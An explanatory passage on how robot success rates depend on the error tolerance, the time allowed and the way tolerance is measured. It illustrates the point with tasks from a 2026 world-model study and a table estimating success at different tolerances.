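The success rate at a given tolerance is the share of attempts whose error is within it. If the agent behaves exactly as before, loosening the tolerance can raise the rate but not lower it. In the real-arm tests by Ahn and colleagues, for example, every policy succeeded more often at 10 cm than at 5 cm.

*PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) plots success rates against tolerance for robots that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. The model first receives a short clip of the robot interacting with the scene, from which it can infer properties such as friction. The planner then picks the actions whose predicted result best matches an image of the goal, so the tolerance affects only the score, not the robot's behaviour.

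In one task, an arm must hit a puck so that it stops within 3 cm of a target. The method succeeded in 56.0% of 75 attempts, compared with 26.7% for the same model without the clip. The curves show an improvement on this task and a smaller one on a version of the two-jointed reaching task.

We can estimate how much the choice of 3 cm could matter by assuming that the puck's errors are normally distributed around the target, have the same spread in both directions, and match the reported rates at 3 cm.

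| Tolerance | With the clip | Without the clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 cm | 19% | 7% |
| 3 cm | 56% | 27% |
| 6 cm | 96% | 71% |

The same two sets of attempts could produce a gap of 11, 29 or 25 percentage points. The ranking can also change. If one policy always misses by 4 cm, while another misses by 1 cm half the time and by 10 cm otherwise, the second succeeds more often at a tolerance of 3 cm and the first succeeds more often at 5 cm.

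Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare when their tolerances measure different things. In the reaching task of *PhysiCalWorld*, each joint must be within 10° of its target angle. Because the links are 12 and 10 cm long, this lets the fingertip be up to about 5.6 cm from its target. In the final test of the *Reacher* experiments by Fournier and colleagues, the fingertip had to be within 2 cm of its target.

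The success rate also depends on how much time the robot is allowed. In *PhysiCalWorld*, letting the robot replan twice raised success on the reaching task from 61.3% to 93.3% at the same 10° tolerance, and from 52.0% to 82.7% for the model without the clip. A success rate is therefore easiest to interpret alongside the tolerance, the time limit and the distribution of final errors, since readers can use that distribution to work out the rate at the precision their own task needs.
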